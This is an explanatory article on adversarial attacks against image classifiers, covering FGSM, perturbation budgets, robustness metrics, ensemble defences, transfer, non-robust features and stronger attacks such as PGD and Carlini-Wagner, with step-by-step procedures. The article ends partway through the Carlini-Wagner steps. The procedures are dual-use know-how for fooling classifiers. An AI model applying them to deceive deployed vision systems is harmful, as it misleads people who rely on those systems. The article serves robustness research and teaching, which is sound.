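# The fast gradient sign method and whether ensemble defences generalise across attack types

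## Basic concepts of attack and defence on image classifiers

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. It raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount, and a single calculation determines the direction for each pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, introduced the method. An input altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces earlier adversarial examples, made to fool spam filters, to 2004. It credits two research groups with independently finding an effective way to make them for neural networks in 2013.

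Researchers have since proposed many defences. One popular group, ensemble defences, uses several models instead of one. These defences often do well against the attacks their designers tried, but that does not show whether they work against other attacks. Finding out requires a careful definition of what counts as a different attack.

### From pixels to a loss

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the usual 8-bit format, each number is a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness), and a colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its prediction.

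Most experiments use one of three collections of labelled images, whose basic facts the lecture slides *Attacking Neural Networks* list:

- MNIST has handwritten digits in grey, at 28×28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 has small colour pictures of vehicles and animals in ten classes, at 32×32 pixels.
- ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers often scale to 224×224 pixels.

Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* slides (2025) work through a simple classifier on an image of four grey pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. For each class, the classifier multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, which gives a score of −96.8. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, which gives 437.9. A third class, "ship", scores 60.75, so the classifier picks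 "dog", the class with the highest score. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums with simple non-linear steps in between, but it also turns pixel values into class scores. For a CIFAR-10 image, it takes in 3,072 numbers and outputs ten scores.

Two more steps turn the scores into a measure of error. First, the softmax function raises e to the power of each raw score, or logit, and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to 1. In another of the Stanford examples, a picture of a cat scores 3.2 for cat and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The second step is to calculate the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, here −ln 0.13, or 2.04. A classifier that gave cat a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that spread its probability evenly over ten classes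 would have a loss of about 2.3.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose the four-pixel image from earlier really shows a cat. The classifier is then already wrong, so an attack would be unnecessary, but the arithmetic is easy. The dog score is so much higher than the cat score that the loss is in effect the dog score minus the cat score, and the gradient is the dog weights minus the cat weights: 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0. Brightening the third pixel by one unit raises the loss by 2.0, and brightening the fourth by one unit lowers it by the same amount. In a neural network, these rates hold only for images close to the original.

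Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights, which it adjusts to lower the loss on the training images. An attacker leaves the weights alone and searches for a change to the image that makes the loss as large as possible. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) expresses this search mathematically.

### Budgets and norms

The usual definition of an adversarial example limits how much an attacker can change an image, because an attacker without limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, which would not reveal a flaw in the classifier. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call x′ an adversarial example for a natural image x if the distance between the two is at most ε and the model misclassifies x′. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and it is assumed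 to be small enough that the change cannot alter what the picture shows.

Papers differ on whether the classifier must have got x right to begin with, and this later affects the scores. Many require it, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) does, but some count x′ as adversarial whenever the model puts it in a different class from x. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Defence papers normally test untargeted attacks because, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a model that resists them also resists targeted ones.

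Distance needs a measure, and three are common. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which one gets by squaring the changes, adding them and taking the root. The L1 norm is the sum of their sizes. Here are three ways of changing the four-pixel image, with the rise in loss that each one causes:

| Change to the four pixels | Resulting pixels | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Rise in loss |
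|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +2, −2 | 58, 233, 26, 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14.2 |
| 0, +3, +4, 0 | 56, 234, 28, 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 13.4 |
| 0, 0, +8, 0 | 56, 231, 32, 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16.0 |

An L∞ budget of 2 permits only the top row, an L2 budget of 5 permits the top two, and an L1 budget of 8 permits all three. The best way to use the budget depends on the norm. Under an L∞ limit, changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker changes every pixel by the full amount in the direction that raises the loss, which is the idea behind FGSM. Under an L1 limit, changing one pixel leaves less of the budget for the others, and the best attack on this classifier uses the whole budget on a pixel with the steepest gradient.

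Budgets are written as fractions or decimals because most software divides pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of eight steps on the 0–255 scale then becomes 8/255, or 0.0314; *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) gives both forms. Papers that report ε = 0.031 and ε = 8/255 therefore use the same budget. Some code also shifts and rescales the pixel values to a standard spread, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. A budget on that scale needs converting before it can be compared with 8/255.

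Whether a perturbation budget counts as small depends on the images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* describes the change at 8/255 as visible on close inspection in a minority of cases. Far larger changes are reasonable on MNIST, where the digits are practically black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it fair to expect a classifier to handle changes across a range of width 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, since people can easily read the altered digits.

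The norms differ much more on real images than on four pixels. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74 and an L1 length of about 96. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, changing every value by even 3/255 gives an L2 length of about 4.6, which *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) rounds to 5. L1 budgets, by contrast, are small. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses 2 and 4 on CIFAR-10, and 10 and 20 on ImageNet. Yet an L1 budget of 4 lets the attacker change four values from 0 to 1, which is about 32 times the change per value that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, so each budget permits some perturbations that the other rules out.

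### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack, such as basic FGSM, uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. An attacker without that access has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples against their own model and tries them on the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of such examples also fool the target, depending on the models and the data. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and uses its outputs to craft adversarial examples. NIST calls the attack score-based if the outputs include confidence scores and decision-based if they give only the predicted class. Recent query attacks often need fewer than 1,000 queries.

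In principle, a white-box test also covers attackers who know less about the model, since an attacker who knows everything can do whatever they can. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat white-box robustness as implying black-box robustness, but not the reverse. However, a particular white-box attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. One such reason is gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the model with gradients that no longer point towards adversarial examples, though the examples still exist. A gradient attack then finds none, while a transfer or query attack may succeed.

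It is therefore important to test a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without one to be of very limited use. Designing a good adaptive attack takes skill, though. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. They found that no single attack would have worked against all thirteen, and concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

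### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right before any attack, a clean accuracy of 90%. An attack turns 540 of those into errors and 360 survive. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, here 36%. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct images that the attack turns into errors, here 540 out of 900, or 60%. If images that were wrong from the start count as wrong under attack, the conversion is

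robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

or 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. It does not work without the clean accuracy. With the same attack success rate of 60%, a classifier that starts at 70% ends at 28%.

Papers use different denominators to calculate attack success rate. *VoteAlign* (2026), which tests detectors of adversarial images, counts an attack as successful only if the classifier was right before it and wrong after. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as a share of all inputs. In the example above, that definition would add the 100 images the classifier never got right, giving a rate of 64% for the same model and attack.

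Either score applies only to one attack at one budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that finding the worst change within a budget is usually intractable, so every attack is an approximation. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. Running several attacks can give a tighter bound. If a second attack on the same classifier leaves 400 images correctly classified, but only 300 remain correct under both attacks, the union accuracy is 30%, lower than the 36% and 40% from the individual attacks.

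### Two senses of "attack type"

A paper that reports a defence against several types of attack may mean attacks that search differently within the same budget, or attacks that may change the image in different ways. Among the search methods, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and AutoAttack runs a standard set of four attacks. Attacks that change the image differently may use a different norm, a larger budget, or a change that a small norm bound does not cover, such as the slight rotations and shifts that Mądry and colleagues mention. A rotation of a few degrees can change many pixels by large amounts, although a person would still see the same picture.

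Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues say that it tends to overfit to the attack used in training and to the region of permitted changes.

A claim of robustness within a budget covers every image within that budget, however the attacker finds it, so a better search that succeeds there refutes the claim, while a success outside the budget does not. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims to resist L2 changes of length up to 1.5. Adversarial examples with an L∞ norm below 0.1 would not break it, because the claim does not cover them, though they would show that its practical use may be limited. There is also little reason to expect robustness under one norm to bring robustness under another, given how little the L∞ and L1 budgets on CIFAR-10 overlap.

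### What goes by the name of ensemble defence

The name covers four constructions, and a good result for one is not evidence for the others.

- Ensemble adversarial training trains a single classifier partly on adversarial examples made against other, fixed models, and only that one classifier runs afterwards. Kurakin and colleagues credit it with largely overcoming the tendency of adversarial training to produce gradient masking.
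- Other defences run several classifiers on the same image and average their outputs or take a majority vote; Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *E-SMAD*, average the logits of three. This helps only where a change that fools one member fails on others, and so the methods that *Learning from Peers* (2025) reviews train the members to differ.
- A defence can also draw its classifiers at random for each prediction, as *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) does, or give one classifier random views of the image. Randomized smoothing takes the second course, adding random noise to the image many times over and returning the most common answer.
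- A stack joins components with different jobs, as MagNet does with a detector that flags suspicious images and a second network that tries to move them back towards normal ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that in complicated defences the failure of one or two components is often enough to bring down the whole.

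## Making FGSM examples and measuring what they do

To make an FGSM example, an attacker needs a trained classifier, an image with its correct label, and a perturbation budget ε under the L∞ norm. Finding the change within this budget that increases the loss most is usually intractable, so FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation, which is easy to maximise.

### Why the answer is the sign of the gradient

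Let J(x) be the loss on image x with its correct label, g the gradient of that loss with respect to the image, and η the change that the attacker makes. If the change is small, then

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ,

where n is the number of pixel values. The attacker can't alter J(x), so the aim is to make the rest of the sum as large as possible while every ηᵢ stays between −ε and ε. The limit on one pixel doesn't depend on what happens to the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ is ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. This gives the FGSM formula:

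x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

where sign(g) replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or, if the entry is exactly zero, 0. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For the four-pixel image at a budget of 2, that is 2 × 7.1 = 14.2, the figure in the top row of the earlier table.

The formula uses only the sign of each slope, so a pixel with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 2. Under an L2 limit, the best change is instead proportional to the gradient.

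For logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, FGSM finds the worst image within the budget. The classifier computes a score, s = w·x + b, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The loss rises as ys falls, so the worst image is the one with the lowest ys. Since s is linear in the pixels, moving every pixel by ε against the sign of y·wᵢ produces that image and lowers ys by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is −y·w times a positive number, so FGSM makes exactly this change for any ε. FGSM accuracy on such a classifier is therefore its true robust accuracy, not just an upper bound. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25.

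The guarantee does not hold with three or more classes. The gradient then mixes the weights of all the wrong classes in proportions that depend on their current probabilities, which shift as the image changes. Hidden layers add further nonlinearity, so a single step may miss adversarial examples within the budget.

### How invisible changes add up

A tiny change to each pixel can change a classifier's score substantially because an image has many pixels. Suppose a linear classifier takes a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values on the 0–1 scale, and its weights are all either 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255, FGSM's change to each value shifts the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.00031. These shifts are all in the same direction, so they add up to 0.96. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.00031 × √3,072, or 0.017. Both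 changes are the same size under all three norms, but the FGSM change moves the score about 55 times as far.

In logistic regression, lowering the correct class's logit by 0.96 reduces its probability from 0.60 to 0.36, so the model misclassifies the image. A typical random change leaves that probability within half a percentage point of 0.60.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score moves by εmn. This movement grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the weights stay the same size. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so with weights of 0.01 the score would move by 47. Weights seven times smaller would keep the effect of random noise at 0.017, and FGSM would move the score by 6.7. In either case, FGSM moves the score √n times as far as random signs do.

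This reasoning applies to neural networks only if they behave roughly linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they do, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. To check this, they moved an image of a 4 along its FGSM direction and plotted a network's ten class scores. The scores were nearly piecewise linear, and the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of ε.

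### The procedure

Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, gives working code for the whole test on a small MNIST classifier. The steps are these:

1. Put the model in evaluation mode, which switches off the random behaviour that some layers have during training.
2. Classify the clean image. If the answer is already wrong, count it as an error and go to the next image.
3. Calculate the loss using the true label.
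4. Run one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
5. Take the sign of each entry, multiply by ε and add the result to the image on its original pixel scale.
6. Clip the result to valid pixel values, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
7. Convert the image to the scale that the model expects and classify it again.
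8. Count the images that are still correct and divide by the number of test images.

Inkawhich ran this on 10,000 test images at seven values of ε. The attack success rates below follow from his counts.

| ε (0–1 scale) | Still correct | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,912 | 99.1% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 9,605 | 96.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.10 | 8,743 | 87.4% | 11.8% |
| 0.15 | 7,108 | 71.1% | 28.3% |
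| 0.20 | 4,859 | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| 0.25 | 2,718 | 27.2% | 72.6% |
| 0.30 | 1,411 | 14.1% | 85.8% |

The changes become noticeable at ε = 0.15 and are obvious at 0.30, though people can still read the digits. A score at only one ε would hide how much the result depends on ε, since the classifier looks robust at 0.05 and broken at 0.30.

### Choosing the budget and the label

A test should cover a range of budgets, because a larger budget does not always do more damage. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers at budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale, and FGSM caused error rates of 63% to 69% across that range. With a similar one-step attack, accuracy fell from 30.8% at ε = 2 to 27.2% at ε = 8, then rose to 29.5% at ε = 16. This rise is consistent with the longer step overshooting the region where the gradient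 predicts the loss well.

The choice of label in step 3 matters most when the model has trained on FGSM examples. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier this way and found that it got 88.7% of FGSM images right at ε = 8 but only 76.6% of clean ones, although an attack should not improve accuracy. They attribute this to label leaking, in which a single step computed from the true label leaves a simple, predictable pattern in the image that the model learns to infer the label from. They recommend using the model's predicted label instead, or another one-step attack that does not use the true label.

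Switching to the predicted label changes the FGSM example only for images the model gets wrong, because for the rest the predicted and true labels are the same. The switch therefore makes no difference in a test that skips the images the model gets wrong, as Inkawhich's does. Accuracy on such a test can't exceed clean accuracy, but the test may still be too easy for a model that has learned the pattern.

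The least-likely-class variant avoids this. It takes the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, calculates the loss as if that were the right answer, and steps the other way:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the least likely class).

The minus sign lowers the loss for that class, so that the model favours it. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with this variant, accuracy at ε = 8 was 73.4%, below the 77.3% on clean images. The variant also produces more serious errors. ImageNet has many similar classes, and *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) points out that an ordinary untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make the model mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

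### Common errors

The most common way to get a wrong score is to apply ε on the wrong scale. Inkawhich's code normalises each pixel by subtracting 0.1307 and dividing by 0.3081 before passing it to the classifier. Adding 0.3 to the normalised values would change the original pixels by only 0.3 × 0.3081, or about 0.092. The model would then score close to the 87% in the row for 0.10 instead of the 14% for 0.30. The code avoids this mistake by undoing the normalisation before it adds the change. It doesn't need to correct the gradient, because dividing pixels by a positive number doesn't change the gradient's signs.

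Pixel scales vary between models. TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* attacks an ImageNet classifier that takes pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the 0–1 scale. A step of 0.1 there is equivalent to 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, so copying in a step of 8/255 from the 0–1 scale would test the equivalent of only 4/255.

Leaving out the clipping makes the attack look stronger than it is. If ε is 3 in the four-pixel example, FGSM lowers the last pixel from 2 to −1, which is outside the valid range. Clipping it to 0 cuts the rise in loss from 21.3 to 19.3. The effect is greater on MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1, so many of the steps would leave the valid range. Clipping on the wrong scale is worse. White ink has a value of about 2.8 after Inkawhich's conversion, so limiting the converted values to 1 would fade every stroke before the image reached the model, and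 the resulting errors would not be due to FGSM.

A model left in training mode can give scores that are too high or too low. Dropout layers switch off random parts of the network, so the gradient comes from one version of the network and the final answer from another. Batch normalisation layers rescale each image using the other images in the batch, so the answer for one image depends on which others are in the batch. Inkawhich advises including ε = 0 in the test, which catches many of these mistakes. If the accuracy at ε = 0 doesn't match the model's known clean accuracy, the results at other values of ε are unreliable too.

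### The first results

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy presented the original experiments in 2015, using models that are now of historical interest. A softmax classifier is a single layer of weighted sums, like the four-pixel classifier, followed by the softmax function. A maxout network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A radial basis function (RBF) network has units that respond strongly only to images near a stored example.

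| Model | Images | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The budgets are not comparable with each other or with modern ones. The MNIST budget is about 64/255, eight times the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the pixel range.

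The paper's best-known example is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a gibbon after an FGSM step of 0.007. On GoogLeNet's own pixel scale, that step corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. On a 0–1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly twice the smallest change. The example shows how small a change can alter the label, but it is only one image. The error rates in the table measure how often the attack works.

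The networks' high confidence in their wrong answers was part of the evidence that linearity makes them vulnerable. A linear score keeps growing as an image moves in the direction that raises it, even far from any training image. An RBF unit's response fades at that distance, and the RBF network had little confidence in its mistakes. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues failed to train deeper versions that both resisted the attack and fitted the training data.

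### The linear explanation of transfer

Transfer attacks often work even between classifiers with different designs and training images, which limits how much an ensemble can gain from having several members.

In the linear explanation, direction matters more than the exact position of the image, so a change made for one model will raise another model's loss if it points even roughly along the second model's gradient. In the CIFAR-10 calculation above, suppose the attacker's signs match those of the second model's weights at only 60% of the pixel values. The matches outnumber the mismatches by 20 percentage points, so the score still moves by 0.2 × 0.96, or 0.19, about eleven times the effect of random signs. To explain why the gradients would line up at all, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data,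 and that this classifier is much the same whichever subset of the data it learns from.

If so, the models should give the same wrong answer. To test this, the researchers made FGSM examples against a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear before its final step, and to an RBF network, which is not. On the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap is because the RBF network made fewer mistakes overall. When the researchers counted only the examples that each model also got wrong, agreement with the maxout network was 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network.

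The difference fits the explanation, but 54.3% is high for a model that was supposed to be unlike the others. Guesses spread evenly over the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network is itself partly linear. The agreement may also arise because some digits look alike, so that any two classifiers would confuse a 4 with a 9. The test does not separate these two explanations, and the researchers claimed only that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer.

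Later measurements fit the idea that a crude direction transfers better than a precise one. Kurakin and colleagues made examples against four ImageNet classifiers with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, kept those that fooled the model they were made for, and tested them on the other three. FGSM examples fooled another model 47% to 59% of the time. Examples from the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, did so 30% to 46% of the time. An iterative least-likely-class attack fooled its own target more than 99% of the time but another model only 9% to 15% of the time. The researchers suggest that this may be because repeated steps overfit to the details of one network. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, since the models also get about a fifth of clean images wrong.

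### Non-robust features

The main rival explanation is that adversarial examples arise from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to lower it. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. An ordinary classifier learns both kinds because training rewards accuracy, whether it comes from a faint texture that predicts "cat" or from a pair of ears.

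Their central experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain real information about classes. They used PGD to change each CIFAR-10 training image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", with only the nearly invisible change connecting it to that label. A new classifier trained on these seemingly mislabelled images got 63.3% of unaltered test images right, where guessing would get 10%. The patterns the attack added must therefore also occur in real images of those classes.

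In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the attack might also have added faint traces of robust features, and attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to them. A stricter version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. Ilyas and colleagues always moved images to the next class in a fixed order, so every picture of a dog got the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on the visible content would learn these wrong labels and fail on normal images, but the new classifier still got 43.7% right.

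They also tried removing non-robust features by starting from unrelated images and building a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. This is strong evidence that vulnerability depends on the features in the data as well as on the form of the network. Adversarial training on the original images still gave much higher robust accuracy, at 82.5%.

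On this account, examples transfer because models trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the altered images.

### How later work judges the two explanations

Ilyas and colleagues accept that the success of FGSM supports the linear explanation, but consider it incomplete. Some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The linear explanation is partly compatible with their own, which is based on non-robust features. A linear classifier with thousands of small weights relies on thousands of weak cues, and FGSM shifts the input against all of them at once. Linearity explains why these small effects add up, and non-robust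 features explain why separately trained models respond to the same cues.

Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example either. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built an attack that moves an image towards a chosen wrong class on one network while keeping ten similar networks on the right answer. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time. Training on the relabelled images from Nakkiran's attack gave only 2.5% accuracy on normal images, compared with 23.7% for PGD. Some adversarial examples are therefore specific to a single network. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such examples exist and noted that the examples without useful features also did not transfer, as their account predicts.

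Researchers also disagree about how useful non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these features help little when a model learns without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of images, while robust features remain useful. They conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training. This weakens the claim that non-robust features are genuine properties of the classes, but it leaves the account of transfer mostly intact for labelled training, which most classifiers in these experiments use.

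Recent work tends to treat both explanations as partial. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier arguments that linearity is not sufficient, and adds that non-robust features can't explain why robust models shrink the whole range of images they accept as a class instead of just ignoring certain cues. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that networks are also vulnerable because they store features in overlapping directions, so a small push along one disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), found that they could control a model's vulnerability by manipulating this overlap.

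Transfer can also depend on cues that people can see. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples made against adversarially trained models transfer especially widely because they disrupt broad visual features that many models share. Examples made against ordinary models target narrower details and are more specific to the original model, though they still transfer well between closely related designs. An attacker who can't inspect the target model may therefore do better by making examples against an adversarially trained model than against an ordinary one.

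## What an FGSM score shows and how stronger attacks check it

FGSM is often the first attack that researchers run against a classifier, and some run no other. It needs one gradient per image and has only one setting, ε, so two laboratories that attack the same model with the same ε, images, labels and pixel scale should get the same score. Stronger attacks also have step sizes, step counts and starting points, and a poor choice of these can make a weak classifier look robust. But FGSM is a weak attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that it was designed to be fast rather than to find the best change to an image.

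### Why a failure proves more than a pass

When FGSM makes a classifier err, anyone can verify the error by measuring the change to the image and running the classifier on it. A robust accuracy of 36% under FGSM therefore means that at least 64% of the test images are either misclassified already or open to attack. If the classifier labels an altered image correctly, that shows only that it withstands the one change FGSM tried. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so there are 2³⁰⁷² ways to move each value up or down by ε, besides all the smaller changes.

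A single large step can miss an adversarial example that smaller steps would find. Suppose that raising one pixel by d gives the correct class a lead of (d − 2)² − 1 over its nearest rival. The lead starts at 3 and is negative when d is between 1 and 3, so the classifier is wrong there. Because the lead initially shrinks as d rises, FGSM with ε = 4 jumps to d = 4, where the lead is 3 again. The classifier still labels that image correctly, although two steps of 1 would have reached d = 2, where the lead is −1.

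Real classifiers show the same gap. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist PGD and attacked it at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. For at least a tenth of the test images, therefore, the classifier withstood FGSM but not PGD.

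### Repeating the step: BIM and PGD

The basic iterative method replaces FGSM's one large step with several small ones:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α along the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of its original value and within the valid pixel range.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

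Because BIM recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow a loss that curves, as in the one-pixel example. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* used α = 1 on the 0–255 scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8, that gives 10 steps, two more than BIM needs to reach the edge of the budget. On an ImageNet classifier, BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48, and FGSM reduced it more only at larger budgets, where the noise begins to destroy the picture.

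FGSM misses more when the task is harder. Carlini and Wagner attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier and let each attack use whatever ε it needed. When any wrong class counted as a success, FGSM and BIM both succeeded on every image, with an average change of about one step on the 0–255 scale. When the attack had to produce a randomly chosen class, BIM succeeded 99% of the time and FGSM 2%. So if FGSM matches BIM on an undefended classifier, that is no reason to expect it to do so on a defended one.

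Projected gradient descent usually differs from BIM by starting from a random point within the budget. The tester can run it from several such points and count an image as withstanding the attack only if every run fails. The "projection" brings the image back within the budget. Under L∞ it is the same clipping that BIM uses, and under L2 it shortens any change longer than ε to length ε.

A random start helps when the gradient at the clean image is misleading. Suppose a one-pixel classifier errs if the pixel falls by more than 3, but a small bump in the loss at the clean image makes the gradient point upwards. With ε = 4, FGSM and BIM both increase the pixel and miss the error. If an attack finds the error from any start more than 1 below the clean value, a uniformly random start between −4 and 4 succeeds with probability 3/8, and at least one of five such starts succeeds with probability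 of about 90%.

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST classifier they had trained to resist PGD, at ε = 0.3. Accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one start, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starts. For five images, they also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This conjecture has held up fairly well for classifiers like theirs, but not for defences that mask their gradients.

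### Changing what the attack maximises: Carlini-Wagner

FGSM, BIM and PGD normally change the input to increase cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, this loss is almost flat. The gradient may then be too small for the computer to represent, even if there is an adversarial example very close to the input.

The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this by working with the logits, the scores before softmax. It also looks for the smallest successful change instead of the most harmful change within a fixed budget. The L2 version works as follows:

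1. Choose a target class t.
2. Write each pixel of the new image x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1). This is between 0 and 1 for any w, so the search needs no clipping.
3. Adjust w by gradient descent to minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′). Here f(x′) is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, with a floor of −κ.
4. Repeat with different values of c. If c is too small, the attack fails to change the label, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary.
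5. Keep the closest adversarial example and round its pixels to valid 8-bit values.

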